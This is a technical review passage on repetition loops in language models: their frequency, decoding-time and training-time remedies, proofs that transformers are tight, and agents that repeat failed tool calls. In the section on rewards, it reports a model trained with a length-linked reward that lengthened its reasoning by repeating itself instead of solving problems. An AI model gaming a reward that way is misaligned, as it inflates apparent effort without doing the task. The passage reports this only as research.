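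Other researchers mostly agree with Pipis and colleagues that larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines failed attempts at AIME problems and counts how many returned to a step the model had already rejected. With greedy decoding, the share was 83% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and 52% for the 7-billion-parameter version. With nucleus sampling, the shares were 48% and 38%. A model can return to a rejected step in different words, so the advantage of larger models isn't limited to verbatim loops. *LoopGuard* (2026) also reports that smaller models fall into loops earlier and more often in long-context tests.

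Which model family loops more often depends on the task. At default settings, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports loops in 0% of prose responses from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B. For structured output, such as itemized lists, Qwen loops more often than Llama, at 21% compared with 16%.

Larger models may get stuck in loops less often but stay stuck for longer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures how far the score of the loop's next token exceeds its rival's once a loop is well established. The median lead rose from 3.0 in a model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in one with a billion. At temperature 1, a lead of 3.0 makes the rival about one twentieth as probable as the loop's token, and a lead of 4.8 makes it less than one hundredth as probable. These models are far smaller than current reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the trend continues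 at that size.

### Loops in newer models

Some models released in 2026 still get stuck in loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at temperature 0.7. With thinking off, the small E2B model looped in seven of eight runs when asked for the 88 constellations. In one example, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans".

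When asked to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, the larger Gemma 4 31B looped in five of eight runs with thinking on and in none with thinking off. The effect of thinking varied between models and prompts. Across all four Gemma 4 models, 46 of 384 runs (12%) with new prompts or random seeds looped. Most of these prompts were rewordings of ones known to cause loops, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

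When allowed longer outputs, the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models also showed what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. The model suggests a fact, expresses doubt about it, then suggests another, continuing for thousands of tokens without settling on one. This persisted after the researchers edited the models to reduce the shorter loops. They suspect that the models haven't learned the fact precisely enough, although their experiments don't establish this. That explanation would fit the derivation of Pipis and colleagues, because a model that has only partly learned an episode title spreads probability over many candidates, while another round of doubt is always easy to generate.

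## Fixes in decoding and in training

Developers can counter loops by changing the decoding rule, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training the model further, which changes the probabilities it computes. Changing the decoding rule takes little compute and works immediately on a trained model. But most such rules only make loops easier to escape, and the model still assigns a high probability to continuing them.

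To compare them, take a model in a loop with two tokens to choose from. The token that continues the loop has a score, or logit, of 8. The exit, a token that hasn't yet appeared in the text, has a logit of 5. At temperature 1, the exit's probability is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^8+e^5}=\frac{1}{1+e^3}\approx 4.7\%$$

If the model faces this choice once per cycle and the logits don't change, the loop lasts about 21 cycles on average.

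### Temperature and truncation

Temperature divides the gap between the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 turns the gap of 3 into 6. The exit's probability falls to 0.25%, and the loop lasts about 400 cycles on average. At temperature 2, the exit's probability is 18%. The usual advice for open reasoning models is to use a fairly high temperature. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the recommended minimum for preventing endless repetition in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ.

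A higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable outside loops. If the token with a logit of 8 is the right digit in a calculation and the token with a logit of 5 is a wrong one, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a mistake from 4.7% to 18%. Pipis and colleagues found that a higher temperature doesn't correct learning errors, so a model may leave a loop without finding the step it was missing.

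Most systems therefore combine temperature with a rule that drops unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, takes tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Inside a loop, these rules may drop the token that would end it. In the example, the loop's next token has a probability of 95.3%, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 keeps only that token. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 narrowly drops the exit token, which is 0.0498 times as probable as the loop's token. Top-k with k = 20 keeps the exit token.

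*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calls a loop locked when the decoding rule leaves no alternative at any token in it. According to the paper, the Qwen developers recommend temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. In the example, these settings leave no way out of the loop, whether the software applies the temperature before or after the truncation. A model is less likely to enter a loop with these settings than with greedy decoding, but they can also keep it in one.

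The researchers fed eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repeats, depending on the model. Without truncation, none were. But removing truncation helped much less when the models wrote freely. Two of them each produced 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON (a text format for data), with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many looped until they reached the limit:

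| Sampling rule | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

After 200 repeats, the median odds in favour of the loop's next token ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to 66 million to 1 in another. At the higher odds, a model is very unlikely to leave the loop in a run of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 1, Llama produced only 47% of the requested items on average, compared with 66% at its recommended settings, while Qwen's share rose from 34% to 40%.

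### Penalties on tokens already used

The multiplicative repetition penalty lowers the logit $z$ of every token that has already appeared:

$$z'=\begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1.2$, the loop token's logit falls from 8 to 6.67, and the exit's probability rises to 16%.

This figure depends on the overall level of the logits, which is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model could just as well have had logits of 18 and 15, or −2 and −5. The same penalty of 1.2 would then give the exit a probability of 50% or 7%, respectively.

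Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested whether shifting every logit by the same amount changes the effect of a repetition penalty. One run added 5 to every logit and another subtracted 5. Without a penalty, the two runs produced identical outputs. With a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed, depending on the model. A penalty that works well for one model may therefore be much too strong or too weak for another.

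Software can avoid the problem by applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, but the penalty then has very little effect inside a loop. The logarithm of 95.3% is close to zero, so multiplying it by 1.2 hardly changes it, and the exit's probability rises only from 4.7% to 4.8%. On four of seven models, Hollows found no setting of this version that suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty does at 1.15 or above.

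Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit, so they don't have this problem. If a token has appeared $c$ times,

$$z' = z-\rho\,[c>0]-\phi\,c$$

where $\rho$ is the presence penalty, $\phi$ is the frequency penalty, and the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared at all. A presence penalty of 1 gives the exit a probability of 12%, whether the loop token has appeared once or a hundred times. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the loop token's logit to 3 after ten occurrences, which gives the exit 88%, and the next repeat lowers it further.

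A frequency penalty grows with each repetition, which matters because self-reinforcement widens the gap the penalty has to close. In the test with repeated passages, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked under top-p 0.9 in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty that counted over the whole text left none locked. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default. A token that occurs once in a 20-token loop can appear at most four times in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts at most 2 from its logit, and the probability of leaving the loop at the exit stays at or below 27%.

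Penalties that count tokens over the whole text cause a different failure in long reasoning. A frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the comma's logit by 60 once it has appeared 200 times, so the model can hardly use commas any more. When Ginart and colleagues ran QwQ-32B at temperature 0 with this penalty, the model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then began repeating another.

All these penalties do the most damage where a text has to reuse its tokens. JSON, for example, needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. When Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fill in 200 real JSON templates, 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1, and only 23% with a penalty of 1.3. Names and lists have the same problem. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), human raters often complained that a penalty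 of 1.15 broke bulleted lists or led to wrong speaker names.

### Bans and penalties on repeated sequences

A ban on repeated n-grams gives zero probability to any token that would complete a string of n tokens already in the text. In the example, the exit's probability becomes 100% when the loop token would complete such a string. With n = 4, no four-token name, phrase or expression can appear twice.

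Contrastive search, which Su, Lan and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for repetition in the model's internal activations instead of the text. From the $k$ most probable tokens, it chooses the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\max_j s(h_v,h_j)$$

where $s$ measures how similar the activations for $v$ are to those for an earlier token $j$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the exit in the example wins if its highest similarity is more than 0.60 below the loop token's. This could happen in an established loop, since Duan and colleagues found that the activations for the same word in successive copies become almost identical. But similarity can't exceed 1, so this penalty has a ceiling too.

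Weidmann and colleagues test a penalty called DRY, which applies to a token only if it would extend a repeated passage. Let $m$ be the number of tokens just before the candidate that match an earlier passage followed by the same candidate. With the default settings, DRY changes the candidate's logit when $m$ is at least 2:

$$z'=z-0.8\times 1.75^{\,m-2}$$

In the example, the probability of the exit is 37% for a match of four tokens, 78% for five, and 99% for six.

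Across three small models, DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a repeat of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. The multiplicative penalty reduced it to 8.3% and the n-gram ban to 4.3%. Weidmann and colleagues then measured the effect on ability in a compressed version of Llama-3-70B, using MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of ten; MMLU, a broad knowledge test; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

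| Rule | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reaches a less favourable conclusion about DRY. In its tests on smaller models, DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. Derivations often reuse expressions, and DRY acts on repeats as short as three tokens. The disagreement may come from the different models or from the length of the working-out, since longer texts contain more matches. Both teams have a stake in the result, since DRY's inventor co-wrote *Don't Repeat Yourself* and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* proposes a replacement for part of DRY.

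DRY also fails on some structured text. To protect formatting, it doesn't match across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and never penalizes those tokens. If the longest stretch between these tokens in a loop is $g$ tokens, the match length $m$ can't exceed $g - 1$, so the penalty stops growing. For $g = 6$, the penalty never exceeds 4.29, which is too small to break many established loops. When six models wrote freely with DRY on, 199 loops still occurred, and $g$ was 7 or less in every one.

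The proposed remedy penalizes a token according to how often it has already followed the same 24 tokens. The penalty is 0.8 after two earlier occurrences, 2.4 after three and 7.2 after four, regardless of line breaks. Five models wrote 1,800 structured outputs with each rule. With the recommended settings, 319 outputs looped until the limit, compared with 150 when DRY was added, none with DRY and the counting rule together, and one with the counting rule alone. Without DRY's original penalty, accuracy on the mathematics tests returned to normal. The counting rule still impaired copying. On 16 copying tasks, two models made 160 attempts each with every rule. They succeeded 126 and 120 times with the recommended settings, 29 and 17 times with DRY, and 76 and 62 times with the counting rule alone.

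Ginart and colleagues take their penalty from file compression. A compression program stores a repeated passage as a short reference to its earlier copy, so a token that continues the passage adds almost nothing to the file. A new token adds more:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits the token would need, leaving out terms that are the same for all tokens. With a window of 512 tokens, $\Delta$ runs from about −1 for a token that extends a long repeat to about 17 for one that doesn't appear in the window. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.15. On science questions and AIME problems, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then had almost no endless repetition, even at temperature 0, and about the same accuracy as before. With the best multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of low-temperature responses still repeated endlessly.

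At that strength, the penalty can narrow the gap between two tokens by at most 0.15 × 18 = 2.7. In the example, this raises the probability of the exit to 43%, so greedy decoding would still continue the loop. The penalty must therefore work mainly by discouraging repeats early, before self-reinforcement makes the gap too large.

### After the model leaves a loop

A model that leaves a loop may still fail to finish its task. In the structured outputs from Qwen3-4B, DRY with the counting rule reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 59 to zero, but the share of runs in which the model finished its reasoning rose only from 62% to 66%. Some of the unfinished runs may have needed more than 3,000 tokens.

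The remaining content did not become more accurate either. The researchers measured accuracy on 24 tasks with known answers, using an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing entries. With the recommended settings, Qwen and Llama scored 31.3% and 31.5%. With DRY they scored about 19% and 25%, and with the counting rule alone about 27% each. When a model can't produce another correct constellation, a penalty against repeating the last one may lead it to output a made-up name instead.

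Weidmann and colleagues also say that DRY doesn't address semantic repetition. A penalty on exact strings can even hide it, since the model can still repeat the same content in different words.

### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

Training can reduce the preference for the loop itself. The unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues (2019) adds a term to the ordinary loss at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

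where $C_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared, apart from the correct next one. If $\alpha = 1$, an earlier token with a probability of 40% adds 0.5 to the loss, and one with 90% adds 2.3. A sequence-level version has the model write its own continuation and applies the same kind of term to tokens in repeated n-grams.

DITTO, the method of Xu and colleagues in *Learning to Break the Loop*, targets self-reinforcement. The researchers take a sentence from the training text and repeat it until it fills the model's context. If $p_n$ is the probability of a given token in the $n$-th repeat, the loss is

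$$-\log\bigl(1-|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when $p_n$ equals $\lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with 80% probability in one copy should have 40% in the next. Half the updates use this loss and the other half train on ordinary text, so the model still learns that some repetition is normal.

The table compares the methods on Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding:

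| Training | Repeated four-word strings | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | |

Unlikelihood training on sequences removed the most repetition, but the model's continuations were often barely related to the opening text, and human raters preferred DITTO's continuations in 65% of comparisons. When the researchers fed the models repeated sentences, the models with unlikelihood training still gave each new copy a higher probability than the last, while the probability fell quickly in the DITTO model.

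DITTO therefore comes closer than any decoding rule to removing a cause of repetition, the self-reinforcement of whole sentences. But its greedy output still contained 20 times as many repeated strings as human text, so something else must produce much of the shorter repetition. DITTO also discourages exact repeats whether the model or the user wrote the original, which could be a problem when a user supplies a log file or asks for the same line many times. The main tests used encyclopedia articles and news summaries, which rarely need such repeats.

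### Looping outputs as rejected examples

Recent work also uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

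*DharmaOCR* applies this to models that transcribe images of Portuguese documents. The researchers first trained five models to imitate correct transcriptions. For the next stage, they collected four model outputs and a reference transcription for each document, had another model score them, and kept 49,170 pairs. They used looping outputs as the rejected examples wherever possible. The table converts the reported looping rates into pages out of 496. The quality score runs from 0 to 1.

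| Model | Looping pages before DPO | Looping pages after DPO | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

Looping fell in all five models. The largest relative reduction, reported as 87.6%, is a fall from eight pages to one, so the exact percentage means little. The result for Gemma is stronger evidence because it involves many more pages. Quality hardly changed, except in the smaller Qwen model, where it fell. That model had looped on only three pages before any of this training, although its transcriptions were much worse.

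The pairs also taught the models to prefer accurate and well-formatted transcriptions, so the looping examples may not account for all of the improvement. Repeating the training without looping outputs among the rejected examples would help settle this. The results also don't show whether the models now avoid starting loops or leave them sooner.

### Rewards that cause or punish repetition

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own complete outputs, so it can penalize loops that never occur in human text, but it can also create them. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained with a reward that depended partly on the length of its reasoning. After enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. A penalty on repeated n-grams improved results on later tests and shortened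 the reasoning. It worked best when the researchers applied it to the repeated tokens instead of lowering the score of the whole output.

In that case, the reward was a cause of the repetition, and the penalty only counteracted it. The researchers needed a stronger penalty when the model solved few problems, because the reward then favored long reasoning more strongly.

Penalizing repetition in training can reduce accuracy, as it can in decoding. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, tests a version that subtracts from the reward the share of tokens in repeated three-token strings. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5% or so on GSM8K, 8% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME 2024. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest applying it to longer repeated strings and giving it a smaller weight.

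*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies an n-gram penalty only when the repetition rate exceeds a threshold, which can leave ordinary reuse unpenalized. It also matches each sentence with the most similar earlier one and counts how often a sentence recurs with much the same meaning. This is one of the few remedies that could act on a semantic loop, though it may also count a useful check as a repeat. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) penalizes repetition more heavily the earlier it begins, and reports steadier training of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems.

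### Scoring runs that reach the token limit

Training runs need a limit on output length, and developers usually give a bad score to outputs that reach it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for reinforcement learning, points out that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. In its experiments, leaving cut-off outputs out of the loss made training much more stable and improved accuracy on AIME. The paper also proposes a graded penalty on length, which discourages very long outputs less abruptly.

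If training excludes outputs cut off at the length limit, a model that repeats one sentence until the limit gets neither reward nor penalty, so it learns nothing about stopping from that output. Penalizing every cut-off output does discourage loops, but it gives the same score to an endless repeat and to a proof that needed another hundred tokens. A graded length penalty also penalizes both equally if they reach the same length.

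Developers could use a repetition test to distinguish long but varied outputs from those that repeat, then leave the varied ones out of the loss and penalize the repetitive ones. A test that only matches exact strings would still miss semantic loops.

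## Whether a model is bound to stop

Each repeat of a phrase makes a loop harder to leave. If the chance of leaving falls fast enough, some runs might never end, even when the software samples from the whole vocabulary. Experiments can't settle this because they all have to stop at some point. The mathematical question is whether a model can assign positive probability to text that never ends.

At each step, a run either ends or continues. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) proves that sampling the next token is equivalent to first deciding whether to stop and then, if not, choosing an ordinary token. Only the first decision matters here. Let $h_t$ be the chance that a run ends at step $t$ if it has got that far. The chance that it is still going after $n$ steps is

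$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

and the chance that it never ends is the limit of this product as $n$ grows. A model is tight if the limit is zero, so that all its probability lies on finite texts.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a model that isn't tight. The model has two words, a and b. At the start and after every a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2, and ends with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write b again. A text therefore ends only if the model stops before writing a b, and the probability of that is 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds of the probability goes to endless text, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as leaking.

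### Two worked cases

Suppose first that the end token always has a probability of at least 0.001. The chance that a run is still going after $n$ steps is then at most $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.005% for 10,000. The limit is zero, so the text ends with certainty. Its average length, counting the end token, is the sum of the chances that it is still going after 0, 1, 2 and so on steps:

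$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}0.999^n=\frac{1}{0.001}=1{,}000$$

The average is therefore at most 1,000 tokens. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) uses the same argument for any constant minimum.

Now suppose that the end token's probability at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, so that it starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of continuing at step $t$ splits into two fractions:

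$$1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}$$

Over $n$ steps, the first fractions multiply to $1/(n+1)$ and the second to $(n+2)/2$, because almost everything cancels. The chance that the run is still going is

$$\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

which approaches exactly one half. Most runs that end do so early. About 45% have ended by step 10, and a run that gets past that point has only an 8% chance of ever ending, although the end token remains possible at every step.

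### How fast the end probability may fall

Du and colleagues show that a model is tight if and only if $h_t$ equals 1 at some step or the sum $h_1+h_2+h_3+\cdots$ is infinite. The sum is infinite in the first worked case and only about 0.64 in the second.

We can infer little about how long a model's runs will last from tightness alone. If $h_t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the end probability falls towards zero, but the sum of $h_t$ over all steps is infinite. The share of runs still going after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to zero, so a run ends with probability 1. The average length is still infinite, because those shares add up to infinity.

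In a real model, the end token's probability depends on the text so far, and $h_t$ is an average over all the texts that could have reached step $t$, which is usually impossible to calculate. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore uses a simpler test based on a minimum end probability for each text length. If those minimums add up to infinity, the model is tight.

The average end probability can also fall when no single run is becoming less likely to end. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives each run its own constant end probability, set largely by its early tokens. If these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of runs still going after $n$ steps would again be $1/(n+1)$. The average would fall only because the runs most likely to end tend to finish first.

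A few runs that are very unlikely to end at any given step can dominate the average length. Suppose 99% of runs end with probability 1/500 at each step, and 1% are stuck in a loop that they leave with probability 1/1,000,000 at each step. The average is about 10,500 tokens, and the stuck runs account for 10,000 of them.

### Why transformers are tight

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The proof follows the activations through the network:

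1. The vocabulary is finite and the numbers that encode each token's position are bounded, so the inputs to the first layer stay within a fixed range, however long the text is.
2. Softmax attention takes a weighted average of earlier activations, and an average can't be larger than the largest thing in it.
3. The other parts of each layer are continuous functions, which turn a bounded range of inputs into a bounded range of outputs.
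4. After a fixed number of layers, the final activations are therefore still within a fixed range. The softmax gives the end token a positive probability everywhere in that range, and this probability has a minimum above zero.

This reduces the problem to the first worked case, with an unknown minimum in place of 0.001. The argument applies to any other token too, so self-reinforcement can't reduce the chance of leaving a loop to zero, and the loop will end if the software samples from the full vocabulary.

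The number of layers matters because each layer can widen the range. A recurrent network updates a running memory at every token, so the number of updates grows with the text. Du and colleagues construct one whose memory increases by 1 at each step. The end token's score falls further behind each time, and its probability at step $t$ is $1/(e^t+1)$, counting from zero. This model stops with a probability of only about 70%. Recurrent networks with bounded activations don't have this problem.

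The theorem doesn't establish how large the minimum is. If the end token's score can fall 20 below the top token's, its probability can be as low as about two in a billion, and the guaranteed upper limit on the average length is around 500 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, generating that many would take about eight weeks, which for a user is effectively endless.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer may round a small enough probability to zero. A limited context window is less of a problem. If the software drops the oldest tokens when the window is full, the model can receive only finitely many inputs, and the smallest of finitely many positive probabilities is still positive. If it stops the run instead, generation ends there. *BEAVER* (2025), a method for verifying language models, requires generation to end with probability one, and notes that a maximum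 length ensures this.

### How a decoding rule can remove the end

A tight model's texts end with probability one when each token is sampled from the full vocabulary, but most software doesn't sample that way. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) examine whether the guarantee still holds for other decoding rules. They call a rule consistent with a tight model if the texts it produces also end with probability one.

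Suppose that at every step 20 ordinary tokens have a probability of 4.9% each, the end token has 0.1%, and many rarer tokens share the remaining 1.9%. This model is tight, meaning that full sampling ends the text with probability 1, and it does so after 1,000 tokens on average. Greedy decoding never ends the text, because the end token is never the most likely. Top-k sampling with k = 20 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 never end it either, because the first keeps only the 20 ordinary tokens and the second keeps only 19 of them.

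Welleck and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a tight model that always ranks the end token last. Any rule that drops even one token at each step then drops the end token. Beam search fails in the same way. This proves only that such a model exists, so they also tested some trained models.

In one experiment, small recurrent networks trained on sentences from Wikipedia could write up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With full sampling, every text ended. With greedy decoding, about 12% of texts from the simpler type of network didn't end, compared with 1.5% from an LSTM, a type with a more elaborate memory. Nucleus sampling with a very low threshold of 0.2 left about 0.1% unfinished. In another experiment, the smallest GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, and 38% of its greedy continuations were unfinished after 500 tokens.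 Some of them might have ended later, but the human passages rarely came close to 500 tokens.

One remedy is to always keep the end token among the candidates. With this change, top-k and nucleus sampling never make the end token less likely than the model does, so the guarantee holds for them too. In the example with 20 ordinary tokens, the end token's probability becomes 0.102%, and the text ends after about 980 tokens on average. The change doesn't help greedy decoding, which would still never choose the end token. Also, if nucleus sampling has dropped every token except the one that continues a loop, adding the end token only lets the model repeat itself or stop, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

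### Models with a built-in end

Welleck and colleagues also changed the model itself, so that even greedy decoding has to stop. In their self-terminating model, the end token's probability at step $t$ is

$$q_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer sets and $\sigma_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at step $i$. Each step multiplies the product by another number below 1, so the end probability can only rise. It is always at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Once it exceeds one half, no other token can beat it and greedy decoding stops. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this happens by step 693 at the latest.

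In the GPT-2 experiment, the self-terminating version finished every text within 500 tokens, while the ordinary model left 38% unfinished. This was guaranteed because the experiment used $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, which forces greedy decoding to stop by about step 277. The model also became worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising from 20.92 to 27.25.

In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) blame this on the rule that the end probability can never fall. Suppose the training data consists of "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl", equally often. After "boy", the end token should have a probability of 50%. After the comma, the end probability should drop to almost zero, but in the 2020 model it must stay at 50% or more. The comma and the five words after it can then each have a probability of at most 50%, so the longer sentence gets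 at most 1/64 instead of 1/2.

Their non-monotonic version keeps the minimum but lets the probability move freely above it:

$$q_t=(1-\sigma_t)\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr)+\sigma_t$$

Only the current $\sigma_t$ matters, and a high value now favours ending. The end probability can rise at a full stop and fall again if the text continues. Its minimum still approaches 1 as the text gets longer, so greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling must all end eventually.

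Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages and used greedy decoding. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Model | Perplexity | Unfinished after 1,000 tokens | Greedy decoding must stop by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.72 | 27% | no limit |
| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.00001 | 20.69 | 23% | 69,315 |
| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.00005 | 20.76 | 24% | 13,863 |
| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.0001 | 20.86 | 22% | 6,932 |
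| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.0005 | 21.63 | 7% | 1,386 |

With the smallest $\varepsilon$, the model predicts text as well as the ordinary one but hardly reduces the number of unfinished texts. The difference between 27% and 23% is well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 8 to 10 percentage points). GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens, and for the three smaller values the guarantee takes effect well past that limit. Only the largest value clearly helps, and it makes prediction worse. The best evidence for the guarantee itself comes from recurrent networks, which can write much longer texts. Choi and colleagues ran these up to about 100,000 tokens, and the unfinished share fell to zero for both self-terminating versions but not for the ordinary networks.

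The 2020 version did worse than ordinary GPT-2 in some of these tests. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and nucleus sampling at 0.2, it left 73% of texts unfinished after 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for ordinary GPT-2 and 21% for the non-monotonic version. This is likely because its probability of ending the text can't fall once it has risen, so that probability has to stay low for as long as the text might continue.

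A minimum that does little against greedy loops can still cut many texts short under full sampling, where every step is another chance to stop. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the minimum alone ends at least half of all sampled texts within 372 tokens, and fewer than 1% can pass 1,000. This does little harm to short Wikipedia passages, but it would ruin a reasoning model. For 30,000 tokens of reasoning to have a 90% chance of not being cut off by the minimum, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0000000002. Greedy decoding would then be certain to stop only after about three billion tokens, so an ordinary cap on tokens would be far more useful.

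### An end in the right place

A guarantee of stopping doesn't prevent loops. Welleck and colleagues point out that a model can still enter a repetitive cycle under their modified sampling rules, although the text will eventually end. The built-in minimum probability of stopping depends only on the number of tokens so far, so at a given length it is the same whether the model is one line from finishing a proof or repeating a sentence for the twentieth time.

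A model learns where to stop only through training, and later training can weaken what it has learned. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of models for conversations in autism therapy, gives each model a complete reference answer and measures the end token's probability right after it, then at each of the next 16 greedy steps. DPO training lowered this probability compared with a model trained only to imitate sample answers, and a modified form of DPO restored most of it. The effect may depend on the training pairs, since DPO reduced looping in *DharmaOCR*. A low end-token probability after a reference answer isn't always a mistake, since a good answer could continue for another sentence.

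## Why agents repeat actions that have failed

In one respect, an agent should get stuck less easily than a model that only writes text. When the text-only model repeats a sentence, it has only its own words to build on, while an agent receives outside feedback after every step, such as an error message or a page of search results. New feedback may lead the agent to a different action, but if the feedback stays the same, the agent has to infer that the call is useless.

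Chen and colleagues give a typical example of a loop from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tool-use tasks. Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. It later ran the same search twice more, and the tool correctly returned the same server each time because the agent had never marked it as visited.

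An agent can describe each attempt differently and still make the same call, so the usual remedies for verbatim loops, such as a higher temperature or a repetition penalty, may not help. With a shortened history and greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 57% of its CodeGym runs. This rose to 63% at temperature 0.7 and 66% with a repetition penalty of 1.2. The increases could be due to chance, since each setting was tested only once on 300 tasks, but neither change appeared to reduce the loops.

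### How often agents loop

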